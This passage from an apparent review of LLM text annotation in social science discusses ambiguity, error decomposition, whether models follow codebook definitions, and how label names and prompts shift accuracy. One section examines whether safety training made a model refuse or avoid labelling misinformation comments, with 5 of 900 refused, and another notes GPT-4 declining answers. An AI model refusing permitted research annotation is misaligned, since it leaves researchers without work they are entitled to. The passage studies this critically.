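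Better rules would not have helped this much if the texts had just been hard to read. But the result comes from a single task, and the people who relabelled the texts had also written the new rules after the earlier disagreements. Some of the gain in human agreement may come from that shared experience. The models lacked it, and two of the weakest, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer codebook.

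When some texts remain ambiguous, Nakamura and colleagues recommend reporting a range instead of forcing each text into a class. If 20 of 100 texts are ambiguous and 30 of the other 80 contain the concept, the share of texts with the concept is between 30% and 50%, depending on how one reads the ambiguous ones.

### Dividing the errors between task and model

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, tried to measure how much of a model's error comes from the task itself. They used four datasets from education research, all with ordered labels. The tasks were to place learning objectives on a six-level scale of thinking skills, sort a tutor's moves in a dialogue into four levels, rate on three levels how far a teacher's reply builds on what a student said, and grade the grammar of language learners' sentences on four levels.

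For each dataset they took 150 texts with settled labels and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 label them. Two graduate students in education, who had played no part in settling the labels, then labelled 40 of the texts with the same instructions as the models. Xu and colleagues treat the students' error rate as a measure of how ambiguous the task is. If the students are wrong on a share $h$ of the texts and the model on a share $m$, the model's error divides into

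$$E_{\text{task}} = \frac{h}{h+m}\cdot m, \qquad E_{\text{model}} = m - E_{\text{task}}$$

If the students are wrong on 20% of texts and the model on 30%, Xu and colleagues would attribute $0.20/(0.20 + 0.30)$, or 40%, of the model's error to the task. That is 12 of the 30 percentage points, and they would attribute the other 18 to the model. They do this calculation separately for near misses, where a label is one level off, and for larger errors.

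If the students and the model are both wrong on 20% of texts, the rule attributes 10 points of error to the task and 10 to the model. It does so even if the model made the same mistakes as the students on the same texts, when the natural conclusion would be that the whole error comes from the task. The rule uses only the two overall error rates, so it can't distinguish this case from one where the errors never coincide. Nakamura and colleagues do consider which texts the errors fall on, by sorting texts into agreed and contested ones.

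The same weakness affects Xu and colleagues' main finding. GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks, and by their measure nearly all of the improvement was in the part of the error due to the model. The part due to the task changed by less than one percentage point on each dataset. They conclude that better models reduce model error but can't remove the ambiguity in a task.

That is plausible, but the formula would tend to produce this result anyway. Suppose the students are wrong on 10% of texts, and a new model cuts the error rate from 40% to 30%. The task's part falls from 8 points to 7.5, and the model's part from 32 to 22.5. The formula attributes about 95% of the improvement to the model, whatever its real source, because people make far fewer errors than the model. The study's finding that better prompts also left the task's part largely unchanged has the same problem.

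The study is also small, with only four tasks and two annotators. Its main results rest on 20 texts per task, so one more mistake on a task raises an annotator's error rate by five points, though Xu and colleagues found similar patterns with 30 and 40 texts.

The distinction between near misses and larger errors is more useful, because the models tended to have lower zero-shot scores on tasks where the students made more of the larger errors. Human accuracy was lowest on the task of rating how far teachers build on students' remarks, but the students were mostly one level off, and the model improved substantially after the researchers tuned the prompt on 200 labelled examples. On the tutoring task, the students' accuracy was highest but their errors were mostly larger ones, and no prompt helped much. A few examples can show a model where the line between "medium" and "high" is when people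 place it differently, but examples help less if the categories themselves are unclear.

### Does agreement predict accuracy across tasks?

If contested texts were the main source of variation, models should score higher on tasks where people agree more. Three studies have checked this, and each found a different result.

Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, tested GPT-3.5 on about a dozen tasks using 6,183 tweets and news articles. The tasks included deciding whether a text is about content moderation and what stance it takes on Section 230, the American law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. Across tasks, the correlation between the model's accuracy and the trained annotators' agreement was 0.46, so agreement statistically accounts for about a fifth of the variation in accuracy ($0.46^2 \approx 0.21$).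 With so few tasks, a correlation of this size could well be due to chance.

Gilardi and colleagues also measured accuracy only on texts where both annotators had chosen the same label, which removes most of the effect that the correlation is meant to detect. If two annotators are each independently right 85% of the time on a two-class task, the labels they agree on are 97% correct, so a perfect model would score 0.97 instead of 0.85. If they are right only 70% of the time, it would score 0.84 instead of 0.70. The correlation might have been stronger if the contested texts had been included. Some correlation remains without them, which suggests that tasks with more disagreement are also somewhat harder on the texts that people agree about.

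The same study also found variation that came from a source other than disagreement. When identifying tweets about content moderation with the same codebook, the model was right on 70% of tweets from 2020 and 2021 but only 59% of those from January 2023. Gilardi and colleagues attribute the drop to tweets about the suspension of particular users, which the model misclassified because the prompt contained no example of them.

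Xu and colleagues found no consistent relation between human agreement and zero-shot accuracy on their four tasks. To illustrate this, they contrast the grammar task, which had middling agreement and poor model scores, with the learning objectives task, where both were high. The example doesn't support their finding very well, because the grammar task had the lowest alpha of the four (0.60) and the learning objectives task the highest (0.87), as one would expect if agreement and accuracy rose together. Four tasks are too few to show whether they do.

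The largest of the three studies, *Large Language Model Hacking*, covered 37 tasks and measured a different outcome, how often a researcher would reach a wrong statistical conclusion by using a model's labels instead of people's. It found no significant correlation between this risk and how much people agreed with one another, and it warns researchers not to take high agreement as a sign that a model can do the task.

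The warning is sensible, but the lack of a correlation is weak evidence about contested texts, because the researchers had left those texts out. The alpha they list is exactly 1 for most tasks where it is known and below 1 for only five, so there is little variation in alpha for the risk to correlate with. The study does show that the risk of a wrong conclusion still varies widely without the contested texts, from 5% on detecting humour to over 65% on some tasks that involve ideology or framing.

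Two smaller studies of stance show how agreement between people can affect how good a model looks. For *Beyond Polarization* (2026), four graduate students rated 40 statements as opposing, neutral or supporting. All four gave the same answer on only 37.5% of the statements, and their alpha was 0.56. The researchers compared the model with each student in turn, using the other three as the standard, and the model came at least as close to that standard as the student did in 94% of comparisons. In *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026), which deals with the war in Ukraine, two people labelled the stance of 150 sentences and agreed much better, with a kappa of 0.77. The model's kappa was 0.62 with one of them and 0.58 with the other. Ambiguity can't explain that shortfall, since the two people agreed on 86% of the same sentences. The model looks as good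 as a person on the first task partly because the students agreed less with each other, which made them easier to match.

### Stance and hate speech compared

People might disagree more about hate speech than about stance, which would lower scores on hate speech but not on stance. Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make the only direct comparison in *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Natural Language Understanding*, for which they relabelled parts of three well-known Twitter datasets. They argue that a single tweet often carries too little information to show what its writer thinks, so for most of the tweets they found two more posts by the same user, and three annotators (again the researchers themselves) chose a label after reading all the posts.

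Their alpha was 0.68 for stance on atheism, climate change, feminism and abortion, 0.71 for sentiment towards various topics, and 0.52 for hate speech. The samples are not comparable. Xiao and colleagues chose the 76 hate speech posts from HateXplain because the original annotators had disagreed about them, whereas the 491 stance tweets were all those still online for the four targets. The 0.52 is therefore weak evidence of how much people disagree about hate speech in general.

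The new labels differed from the old ones on 31.7% of the stance tweets, 23.3% of the sentiment tweets and 48.7% of the hate speech posts. Some of the old stance labels were plainly wrong. The original annotators had labeled many tweets with #repealthe8th, the slogan of the Irish campaign to lift a constitutional ban on abortion, as "against" legal abortion, probably because they didn't know Irish politics.

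These data also let us try the ceiling formula on real labels. If we treat the new labels as the truth, $r$ is the share of old labels that stayed the same, and $a$ is a model's accuracy against the new labels. The formula for $K$ classes, with $J$ set to zero, predicts the model's score against the old labels. The table applies it to GPT-4o.

| Task (classes) | Old labels that match the new | GPT-4o against new labels | Predicted score against old labels | Actual score against old labels |
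|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance (3) | 68.2% | 92.5% | 64.3% | 64.8% |
| Sentiment (2) | 76.7% | 89.2% | 70.9% | 78.3% |
| Hate speech (3) | 51.3% | 65.8% | 42.1% | 46.1% |

The prediction is almost exact for stance. On the other two tasks, GPT-4o scored about seven and four points higher against the old labels than it would have if its errors were independent of the annotators' errors, so it must have shared some of the old annotators' readings. In all three tasks, though, most of the gap between the high and low scores comes from changing the labels. Judged only against the old labels, GPT-4o would seem mediocre at stance.

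The new labels are an imperfect standard for judging the old ones, because they record what a user believes, while the old ones were meant to record what a tweet expresses. Given only the original tweet, GPT-4o matched the new stance labels 69% of the time, compared with 92% when it had the extra posts. Many of the apparent errors in the old labels are therefore reasonable readings of a tweet on its own. On hate speech, GPT-4o matched the new labels 66% of the time with the extra posts and 63% without them, so more information about the writer doesn't remove whatever makes those posts hard to classify.

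Other studies give no sign that people always disagree more on one of the two tasks. For stance, *Beyond Polarization* has an alpha of 0.56, and Sabbaghan and colleagues' vaccine tweets have a kappa of 0.778. *USDC* (2024), a dataset of long online conversations in which annotators could also choose degrees of stance such as "somewhat against", has kappas of 0.62 and 0.55 between pairs of people. The figures for hate speech vary more. Waseem and Hovy reported agreement of 0.84 with their reviewer, but Waseem found agreement of only 0.14 between those labels and new ones for some of the same tweets. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, notes that low agreement is common even under detailed guidelines, citing work on German posts as an example. All these figures also depend on the number of classes and their balance, so the overlap between the two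 tasks' ranges is more trustworthy than any ranking of the individual figures.

People who label vaccine tweets mostly disagree about whether a tweet takes a side, as Espinosa and Salathé's experts did, while much of the disagreement in hate speech data is about how bad a post is. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that 42.6% of all disagreement in HateXplain is between "hateful" and "offensive". Annotators disagreed on 67.9% of the offensive posts and 35.5% of the normal ones.

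Although the classifiers in that study were trained on HateXplain's own labels, they were more than 22 points less accurate on posts that annotators had disagreed about than on the rest. Even the classifier that learned each annotator's labels separately had a gap of 28 points, and it was right on only 24.5% of contested offensive posts.

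## Does the model apply the researcher's definition or its own?

A model can also miss the reference label on texts that every annotator agrees about. Suppose the annotators follow a written rule that a nurses' strike is not a protest, while the model uses the ordinary meaning of the word and calls it one. The model will then mislabel every such strike, even though the annotators agree on all of them.

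### Two meanings of one word

Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, describe this problem using Adcock and Collier's (2001) distinction between background and systematized concepts. A background concept is the broad set of meanings people attach to a word such as "protest". A systematized concept is the precise version one study adopts, usually in its codebook. For example, the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, counts rallies in support of a person or issue as protests, but CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events, does not.

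*What is a protest anyway?* (2025), a later paper by Halterman and Keith, compares four definitions of protest. One requires "a large number" of people, another at least three, and a third has no minimum. Two count strikes as protests, and one explicitly excludes them.

A model may apply the background concept because the prompt gives no definition, as when a researcher just asks "Is this a protest?" It may also do so when the prompt includes the whole codebook, if the codebook has little influence on its answers.

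The accuracy a model loses by applying its background concept instead of the researcher's definition depends on the texts. If the two give different labels to a share $d$ of a dataset, a model that applies the background concept flawlessly has an accuracy of $1-d$. For a codebook that excludes strikes, $d$ might be 0.03 in ordinary news and 0.30 in news from a year of labour unrest, so the same model with the same prompt would score 97% on the first collection and 70% on the second.

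### Three codebooks and a rule about elephants

Halterman and Keith used three political science codebooks to test whether models follow written definitions. The BFRS codebook has 12 categories for news reports of political violence in Pakistan, the Crowd Counting Consortium's has 8 for protest events, and the Manifesto Project's has 142 for sentences from party manifestos. They used small open models so that others could repeat the work.

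The easiest checks needed no labelled data. Most of the models could name a category when given its definition, copied word for word from the codebook. But all of the models changed some of their answers when the categories appeared in a different order, even though the order shouldn't affect how the definitions apply.

The harder checks used the Pakistani data. In one, Halterman and Keith added a note to the codebook that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added a remark about supporting elephants to the document. The model should reject the category only when both the note and the remark are present. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 (8B) did badly on this. They also did worse when the category names were replaced with "LABEL_1" and so on, and when each name was paired with another category's definition. The models evidently got much of their information from the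 names.

Individual errors also suggest that the model doesn't always apply the researcher's definition. The Manifesto codebook states that its category for supporting welfare "excludes education", but Mistral put a sentence calling for more education funding there. Another event fitted the definition of a demonstration, but Mistral labelled it a rally, apparently because the word "rally" was in the report's opening sentence.

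The table gives weighted F1, the average of the classes' F1 scores, with larger classes counting for more. Halterman and Keith then tried instruction tuning, which means showing the model the codebook, a text and the correct label many thousands of times, and adjusting the model to make that label more likely.

| Codebook | Always the most common category | Llama 3.1 (8B), zero-shot | Llama, tuned | Mistral 7B, zero-shot | Mistral, tuned |
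|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence in Pakistan (12) | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| US protests (8) | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Manifestos (142) | 0.03 | 0.19 | not run | 0.15 | 0.38 |

The zero-shot scores come from codebooks that Halterman and Keith rewrote into a fixed layout with separate parts for the definition, clarifications and examples. With the original protest codebook, the two models scored 0.48 and 0.51, no better than always giving the most common answer.

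Tuning helped in every case. The models may have learned to follow the codebook, or they may have learned how these coders label, as BERT does.

### Swapping the definitions

In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used the same two models and three data sources to test whether a model follows the definitions or the category names. They moved every definition to a different category name. If the definition of a riot is now paired with the name "assassination", a model that follows the codebook will label a riot "assassination", and one that relies on the names will label it "riot". The table shows Mistral's results before any tuning, averaged over ten such rearrangements.

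| Codebook | Followed the moved definition | Kept the original label | Gave some other label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence in Pakistan | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% |
| US protests | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% |
| Manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% |

The remaining answers matched no label. On the Pakistani data, rearranging the definitions usually moved Mistral's answers away from the original labels, but seldom to the label that the new codebook called for. A much larger model, Llama 3.3 (70B), followed the rearranged definitions no better on the manifestos. In a smaller test of 200 sentences, it kept the original label on 49.5% and never gave the label that the moved definition called for.

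After fine-tuning, both models scored higher with the normal codebooks. With the rearranged codebooks, they kept the original label more often in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 5 to 29 percentage points. They followed the moved definitions more often in only one combination, by 2 points. So the gains from Halterman and Keith's tuning probably came mostly from learning how the coders label. A researcher who later revised the codebook couldn't count on the tuned model to apply the changes.

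One objection to these tests is that a sensible person would also balk at a codebook that calls riots assassinations. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) reports similar behavior in GPT-4. When asked to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the model declined to answer if the definitions contradicted the label names.

Mohammadi and colleagues also rearranged the correct definitions among the three labels of that task. Their scores suggest that models do not generally put explicit definitions ahead of what they learned in training, although the paper concludes that they do. The scores are Matthews correlations with the original labels, on which guessing scores 0. Of the five ways to misassign three definitions, two move all three, so a model that followed the definitions perfectly would get every text wrong and score −0.5. The other three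 leave one definition in place, and the same model would score 0, which makes its average −0.2. GPT-4 averaged 0.74, against 0.83 with the definitions in the right places, so it was mostly going by the label names. On hate speech, its score dropped more, from 0.42 to 0.27, but was still far above what following the definitions would produce.

### Moving the boundary instead

Researchers want a model to draw the boundary of "protest" where their codebook does, and rarely want it to call a riot an assassination. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, tested more directly whether models follow a given definition. For each of six concepts, they took four or five published definitions and had three recent models label the same texts as included, excluded or indeterminate under each one.

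Definition sensitivity is the share of texts whose label changes between two competing definitions, averaged over all pairs. Some labels would change with any rewording, so Mamaev and colleagues also paraphrased some of the definitions without altering the rules. The paraphrase floor is the share of labels that changed when they did this. Each cell gives the sensitivity and then the floor, in percent.

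| Concept | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 27B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5 / 5.6 | 44.1 / 8.7 | 47.1 / 12.0 |
| Assassination | 53.7 / 11.7 | 40.3 / 15.2 | 48.6 / 12.1 |
| Terrorism | 41.1 / 13.8 | 22.1 / 10.9 | 38.8 / 13.9 |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9 / 7.6 | 30.4 / 11.8 | 21.0 / 11.8 |
| Fake news | 17.2 / 9.7 | 14.3 / 4.9 | 61.0 / 22.2 |
| Hate speech | 3.4 / 1.6 | 5.0 / 2.2 | 2.9 / 1.4 |

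Sensitivity is above the floor in every cell, so changing the rules had an effect beyond changing their wording. Claude's fake news figures mean little, because it received the claims in batches and tended to give a whole batch one label. The individual label changes make sense too. All three models counted a gathering of about a dozen people outside a high school as a protest when the definition required three participants, and excluded it when the definition required fifty. When the Crowd Counting Consortium's 2024 rules, which dropped strikes, replaced its 2021 rules, Gemma switched 264 texts from included to excluded and 10 the other way.

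The models weren't perfectly consistent, though. Two definitions of assassination differed only in that the stricter one required the victim to die, so any text that met the stricter definition also met the looser one. But when models applied the looser definition, they rejected between 4.5% and 9.6% of the texts they accepted under the stricter one.

The definition seems to matter least for hate speech, but disagreement between definitions could hardly have been high because the 600 texts were a random sample of online comments with very little hate in them. Claude included 0.7% of them (about 4 texts) under its strictest definition and 3.3% (about 20) under its loosest. Leaving aside the few indeterminate answers, these two definitions can't disagree on more than 4% of texts. The number of comments counted as hate speech still differed almost fivefold.

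These models respond to definitions much better than Mistral 7B did in the swapping tests. That may be because they are newer and larger, or because it is easier to adjust a category's boundary than to apply a definition that contradicts its name. Nobody has run both tests on the same models. Mamaev and colleagues showed that definitions change the answers, but they had no reference labels to check whether those answers were right.

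### Changing the name of the label

If models rely on category names, renaming a category should change the score, and it did for Mu and colleagues. They replaced each label with words of similar meaning, such as "toxic" or "hateful" for "offensive", and changed nothing else. The table gives GPT-3.5's macro-F1 with the worst and best names, and the number of test texts it misclassified under every name.

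| Task | Worst name | Best name | Wrong under every name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 0.779 (criticism) | 0.864 (complaint) | 43 of 690 (6%) |
| Sarcasm | 0.597 (sarcasm) | 0.672 (ironic) | 58 of 974 (6%) |
| Hate speech | 0.635 (toxic) | 0.712 (hateful) | 302 of 3,380 (9%) |
| Bragging | 0.580 (excessively proud) | 0.662 (bragging) | 160 of 1,340 (12%) |
| Vaccine stance | 0.708 (positive sentiment) | 0.752 (belief in vaccine) | 82 of 559 (15%) |
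| Rumour stance | 0.302 (backing, dismiss, questioning) | 0.333 (support, deny, query) | 475 of 1,114 (43%) |

"Hateful" is closer than "toxic" or "offensive" to what Waseem and Hovy were labelling. "Positive sentiment" was the worst name for vaccine stance, as one would expect given how often tone and stance differ. Oddly, the dataset's own word for sarcasm did worst of the five.

With the best label name, GPT-3.5 was wrong on roughly 880 hate speech tweets, and it got about a third of those wrong under all five names. That share was nearly 60% for vaccine stance and almost 90% for rumour stance. The rumour figure is inflated because Mu and colleagues tried only three sets of names for that task and kept "comment" in all of them. Even so, fewer of the errors depend on the label name in the two stance tasks than in hate speech.

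When the model misclassifies a tweet under all five names, the reference label might be wrong, as Mu and colleagues found for some of these tweets, or the text might be hard to read. The error might also come from a concept that all five names share. No one has sorted the 302 tweets by cause, so the count doesn't measure how often the model applied its own definition.

### Other changes to the prompt

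*Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2024) varied whether the prompt defined the labels, whether it asked for a label or a numerical score, whether it asked for an explanation, and whether it was long or concise. This gave 16 prompts per task, or 8 for sentiment, which had no definitions to include. The study collected 362,928 annotations from three models on four datasets.

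ChatGPT's accuracy can fall when the prompt changes, even if the category definitions stay the same. Asking for an explanation raised the share of film reviews it labelled neutral from 20% to 54% and lowered its accuracy from 46% to 36%. Asking for scores instead of labels lowered its accuracy on news frames, the angles from which headlines present an issue, from 67% to 53%.

*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (Liu, 2026) compares 20 phrasings of the same prompt for each of two tasks. In the task Liu calls interpretive, GPT-4o mini sorted questions by the type of answer needed, such as a person or a location, and its accuracy ranged from 0.546 to 0.808 across phrasings. In the knowledge-based task, it rated the truth of statements checked by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and its scores stayed between 0.755 and 0.770. Liu concludes that knowledge from training makes a model's answers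 more stable, while answers on interpretive tasks are sensitive to wording.

There are two reasons to doubt this. First, the PolitiFact score gives partial credit for near misses on a six-step scale. When Liu counted only exact matches, accuracy fell to about 30%, and pairs of prompts gave the same rating on 46% to 71% of statements. On the interpretive task, two prompts agreed on 71% of questions on average, so individual labels were no more consistent on the knowledge-based task. Second, the PolitiFact prompts defined every rating, while the interpretive task's prompts only listed six category names, including vague ones such as "entity" and "description". Those definitions, rather than the model's knowledge, might have kept the PolitiFact scores stable across prompts.

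Liu's remedy is to run several phrasings and take a majority vote. With ten prompts per vote, agreement between two votes on the question task rose to 0.95. But voting can't remove an error that all the prompts share. For Mu and colleagues, a vote over the five names for hate speech scored 0.697, less than "hateful" alone. *Large Language Model Hacking* attributes only a small share of the risk of wrong conclusions to the prompt.

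### When a definition helps

Several of these studies compared prompts with and without definitions. They used different metrics, so only the two scores within the same row of the table can be compared.

| Study and model | Task | Names only | With definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atreja and colleagues, ChatGPT (macro-F1) | News frames | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| | Toxicity | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| | Rumour stance | 0.37 | 0.38 |
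| Mu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 (macro-F1) | Rumour stance | 0.333 | 0.457 |
| | Hate speech | 0.691 | 0.721 |
| | Vaccine stance | 0.736 | 0.737 |
| Mishra and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B (weighted F1) | Violence in Pakistan | 0.591 | 0.704 |
| | Manifestos | 0.443 | 0.485 |
| | US protests | 0.664 | 0.652 |
| Mohammadi and colleagues, GPT-4 (Matthews) | Hate speech | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.86 | 0.80 |

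Definitions helped most when a category's name didn't make clear what belonged in it. For example, the Pakistani codebook labels a clash between two crowds a "riot" but a clash between students and police a "violent political demonstration", a distinction the names alone don't convey. Definitions didn't help with vaccine stance or the protest categories, whose names ("pro vaccine", "march") already convey roughly the same meaning, and they somewhat hurt performance on a textbook task familiar to GPT-4.

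This explanation was devised after the results were known, and it doesn't explain rumour stance, where nearly the same model gained 12 points in one study and 1 in the other. The Pakistani codebook is also the only one of the three with worked examples, which may explain part of its gain. A higher score doesn't mean that the model is following the rules. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (Mamaev et al., 2026) raised macro-F1 on political events from 0.457 to 0.633 with a fuller codebook, but every method scored below 0.20 in weighted F1 once the names and definitions were shuffled.

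Definitions usually improve accuracy only slightly on hate speech, and Melis and colleagues found that they helped some models and hurt others. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested nine models on five datasets of toxic or hateful comments. Giving the models each dataset's own definition raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0% and changed 11.3% of the answers. With two labels, every changed answer either corrects a mistake or introduces one, so the definition must have corrected about 6.5 answers per 100 texts and introduced about 4.8 new mistakes.

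Casanova and colleagues asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, then used software to score how similar in meaning its answer was to each dataset's definition. Within a dataset, models whose explanations were closer to the definition tended to be more accurate, with a moderate correlation of 0.41. A model may not label texts the way it describes the concept, but the result fits the idea that a zero-shot score partly measures how closely the model's existing concept matches the one in the codebook.

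So when a task's label uses an everyday word in a technical sense, a model will tend to score lower than its general ability would suggest, and its errors will lean towards the ordinary meaning. The empathy task that every 2026 model failed may be an example. Adding the definition is worth trying, especially with newer models, and the codebook that Nakamura and colleagues rewrote suggests that the useful part is explicit rules on what to include and exclude. A better label name may help as much. For GPT-3.5 on hate speech, the choice of one word moved macro-F1 by nearly 8 points, while the full description moved it by 3, but finding the best word requires some labelled texts to check against.

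The model's stated confidence won't show whether its definition matches the researcher's. Casanova and colleagues also gave the models definitions from the wrong dataset. Narrow definitions made the models flag too few comments, by 7 to 12 percentage points, and broad ones made them flag too many, by 9 to 13 points. Average stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91% across all the definitions and was highest with one of the wrong ones.

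## How do topic and domain language change accuracy within one task?

A model can be much less accurate on one set of texts than on another, even with the same labels and definitions, because of what the texts are about. Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Long Live Fine-Tuning* with 900 Reddit comments about three claims that PolitiFact had rated mostly or wholly untrue. The task was to decide whether each commenter accepts the claim ("belief"), corrects it ("fact-check") or does neither ("other").

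Lee and colleagues call the topics of the three claims environment, health and immigration. The environment claim is that one billionaire couple owns almost all the water in California. The health claim is that Donald Trump told Americans to drink or inject bleach to cure COVID-19. The immigration claim is that tattoos on the knuckles of Kilmar Ábrego García, a Salvadoran man, prove that he belongs to the gang MS-13. Trump had posted a picture of the man's hand with the letters "MS13" added digitally. Each topic has 300 comments, 100 per class, so differences in class balance can't affect the scores.

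Lee and colleagues used seven of their nine models without fine-tuning: three Llama models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and BART-MNLI, an older model that scores how well a text supports a statement such as "This text is about [label]." They fine-tuned the other two, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, on comments about each claim.

Each of the seven ran twice, once with generic labels and once with specific ones. The generic labels were "spreads misinformation", "corrects misinformation" and "provides neutral or unrelated commentary". The specific labels were six short words or phrases per topic, such as "outrage" and "endorse" for the water claim. Lee and colleagues converted these back to the three classes before scoring. The table gives macro-F1 with generic labels, then with specific ones. Guessing would score about 0.33.

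| Model | Environment | Health | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-MNLI | 0.31 / 0.54 | 0.28 / 0.34 | 0.27 / 0.27 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.41 / 0.39 | 0.39 / 0.39 | 0.30 / 0.31 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.42 / 0.53 | 0.46 / 0.33 | 0.38 / 0.34 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.45 / 0.43 | 0.49 / 0.47 | 0.45 / 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.45 / 0.59 | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.43 / 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.54 / 0.58 | 0.48 / 0.40 | 0.48 / 0.46 |
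| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 / 0.65 | 0.46 / 0.52 | 0.41 / 0.54 |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Two annotators (kappa) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

With specific labels, Sonnet scores 0.65 on environment and 0.52 on health. Each topic has 300 comments, which gives a score a standard error of about three points. The 13-point gap is therefore probably real, but the two-point gap between health and immigration could easily be chance.

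The annotators agreed least on environment, where Sonnet did best, and most on immigration, so human disagreement doesn't explain the order of accuracy across topics. About 78% of their disagreements involved the "other" class, and they seldom confused belief with fact-checking.

### Is the health claim the hardest?

Lee and colleagues' scores don't support their claim that health is the hardest topic for nearly every model, and environment the easiest, under both sets of labels. With specific labels, health has the lowest score of the three topics for four of the seven zero-shot models, though for Llama 3 (8B) by only 0.01. With generic labels, health has the highest score for four of the seven, and no model scores lowest on health without a tie.

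Replacing the generic labels with specific ones lowered four models' health scores by 2 to 13 points but raised five models' environment scores. So some of a topic's apparent difficulty comes from labels that suit it poorly.

The annotators' instructions suggest why. On health, "belief" covered anger, ridicule and political humour about the bleach remark, as well as plain assertions that Trump had said it. An invented example of the humour is "Bleach smoothies for everyone, doctor's orders!" Calling this belief makes sense because someone who mocks Trump for the remark usually accepts that he made it. But the specific label for belief on this topic was "insistence", and few readers would call the joke insistence. A note on how the classes differ also lists "humour or satire" under "other", so the right answer depends on the kind of joke.

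On the water claim, "belief" included public outrage, hostility to billionaires and calls for a boycott, and one of the specific labels was "outrage". Sonnet's F1 on belief was 0.72 there, compared with 0.46 on health and 0.47 on immigration.

The conversion back to three classes may also have lowered scores. According to the paper, "scepticism" and "photoshop" count as "other", but the annotators' instructions put comments that identify digital manipulation under "fact-check". If the scoring followed the paper's description, a model that answered "photoshop" for such a comment would be marked wrong even though it had understood the comment.

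The prompt also left out the claim. It contained the list of labels, the comment and an instruction to pick a label. The annotators knew which claim each comment was about, although they didn't see the rest of the thread. The model had to work out from a single comment which misinformation the writer might be spreading. A fine-tuned model got this information indirectly by training on 240 comments about the same claim.

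### Did safety training cause the misses?

With generic labels, Sonnet's F1 on belief was 0.17, the lowest of any model. Lee and colleagues think safety training makes the model less likely to say that a comment spreads misinformation, and they note that it refused to label some comments at all.

Sonnet refused to label 5 of the 900 comments, and an earlier Claude model labelled those instead. Even if all five were among the 300 belief comments, they would be far too few to explain the low score. Sonnet's safety training also didn't stop it from getting the best zero-shot score on every topic once the labels were specific.

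A tendency to avoid the accusation could still have lowered the score without causing any refusals. A simpler explanation is that "spreads misinformation" poorly describes a comment such as "Disgusting. Boycott everything they sell", especially for a reader who hasn't seen the claim. The bleach claim is also harder to classify because Trump did speculate at a briefing in April 2020 about using disinfectant inside the body, so a careful reader might not call a comment about the claim misinformation.

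Both explanations predict that specific labels will help, so the study can't separate them. A prompt that stated the claim and offered a label such as "accepts the claim" would come closer to doing so, because that wording isn't accusatory. Neither explanation accounts for the result from Llama 3 (70B), whose F1 on belief was 0.09 on the water claim even with "outrage" among the labels, while the 8B version reached 0.66.

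The labels also affect the paper's main conclusion, that fine-tuning is clearly better. Lee and colleagues compare RoBERTa's 0.62 with the best zero-shot result under generic labels, Haiku's 0.50. With specific labels, Sonnet averages 0.57 over the three topics, which cuts RoBERTa's lead from 12 points to 5. This comparison slightly favours Sonnet, because the researchers chose the specific labels after reading the annotated comments.

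Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the results reveal little about health or immigration in general, because each topic is represented by one claim. The results do show several ways a subject can make a text harder to label, which other studies have examined individually.

### Stance targets that take work to connect to the text

A tweet that reads "He is risen!" opposes atheism without mentioning it. In *Multi-label and Multi-target Sampling of Machine Annotation for Computational Stance Detection*, Liu, Chieu and Chen (2023) tested how much this matters by giving GPT-3.5 and two smaller models the same tweets with four versions of the target: "atheism", "no belief in gods", "religion" and "believe in god". They reversed the reference labels for the last two, so that a tweet against atheism counted as in favour of religion. Scores differed across all four targets, and the models did much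 better with "religion" than with "atheism".

The likely reason is that opponents of atheism mostly write about God. Liu and colleagues found that first asking the model whether the tweet mentions the target explicitly or implicitly brought the smaller Vicuna-13B up to about GPT-3.5's level.

A stance target can be a noun phrase, such as "working from home", or a claim, such as "working from home makes people lazy", and someone can be in favour of the first and against the second. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, on both kinds of target in Chinese online conversations. Every model did worse on claims, by 6 to 12 points of macro-F1, with GPT-5.6 scoring 78.0 on noun phrases and 70.7 on claims. Li and colleagues suggest that claims are harder because they often contain negations or conditions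 that the model has to combine with the text, although a different mix of classes in the two groups could account for some of the gap.

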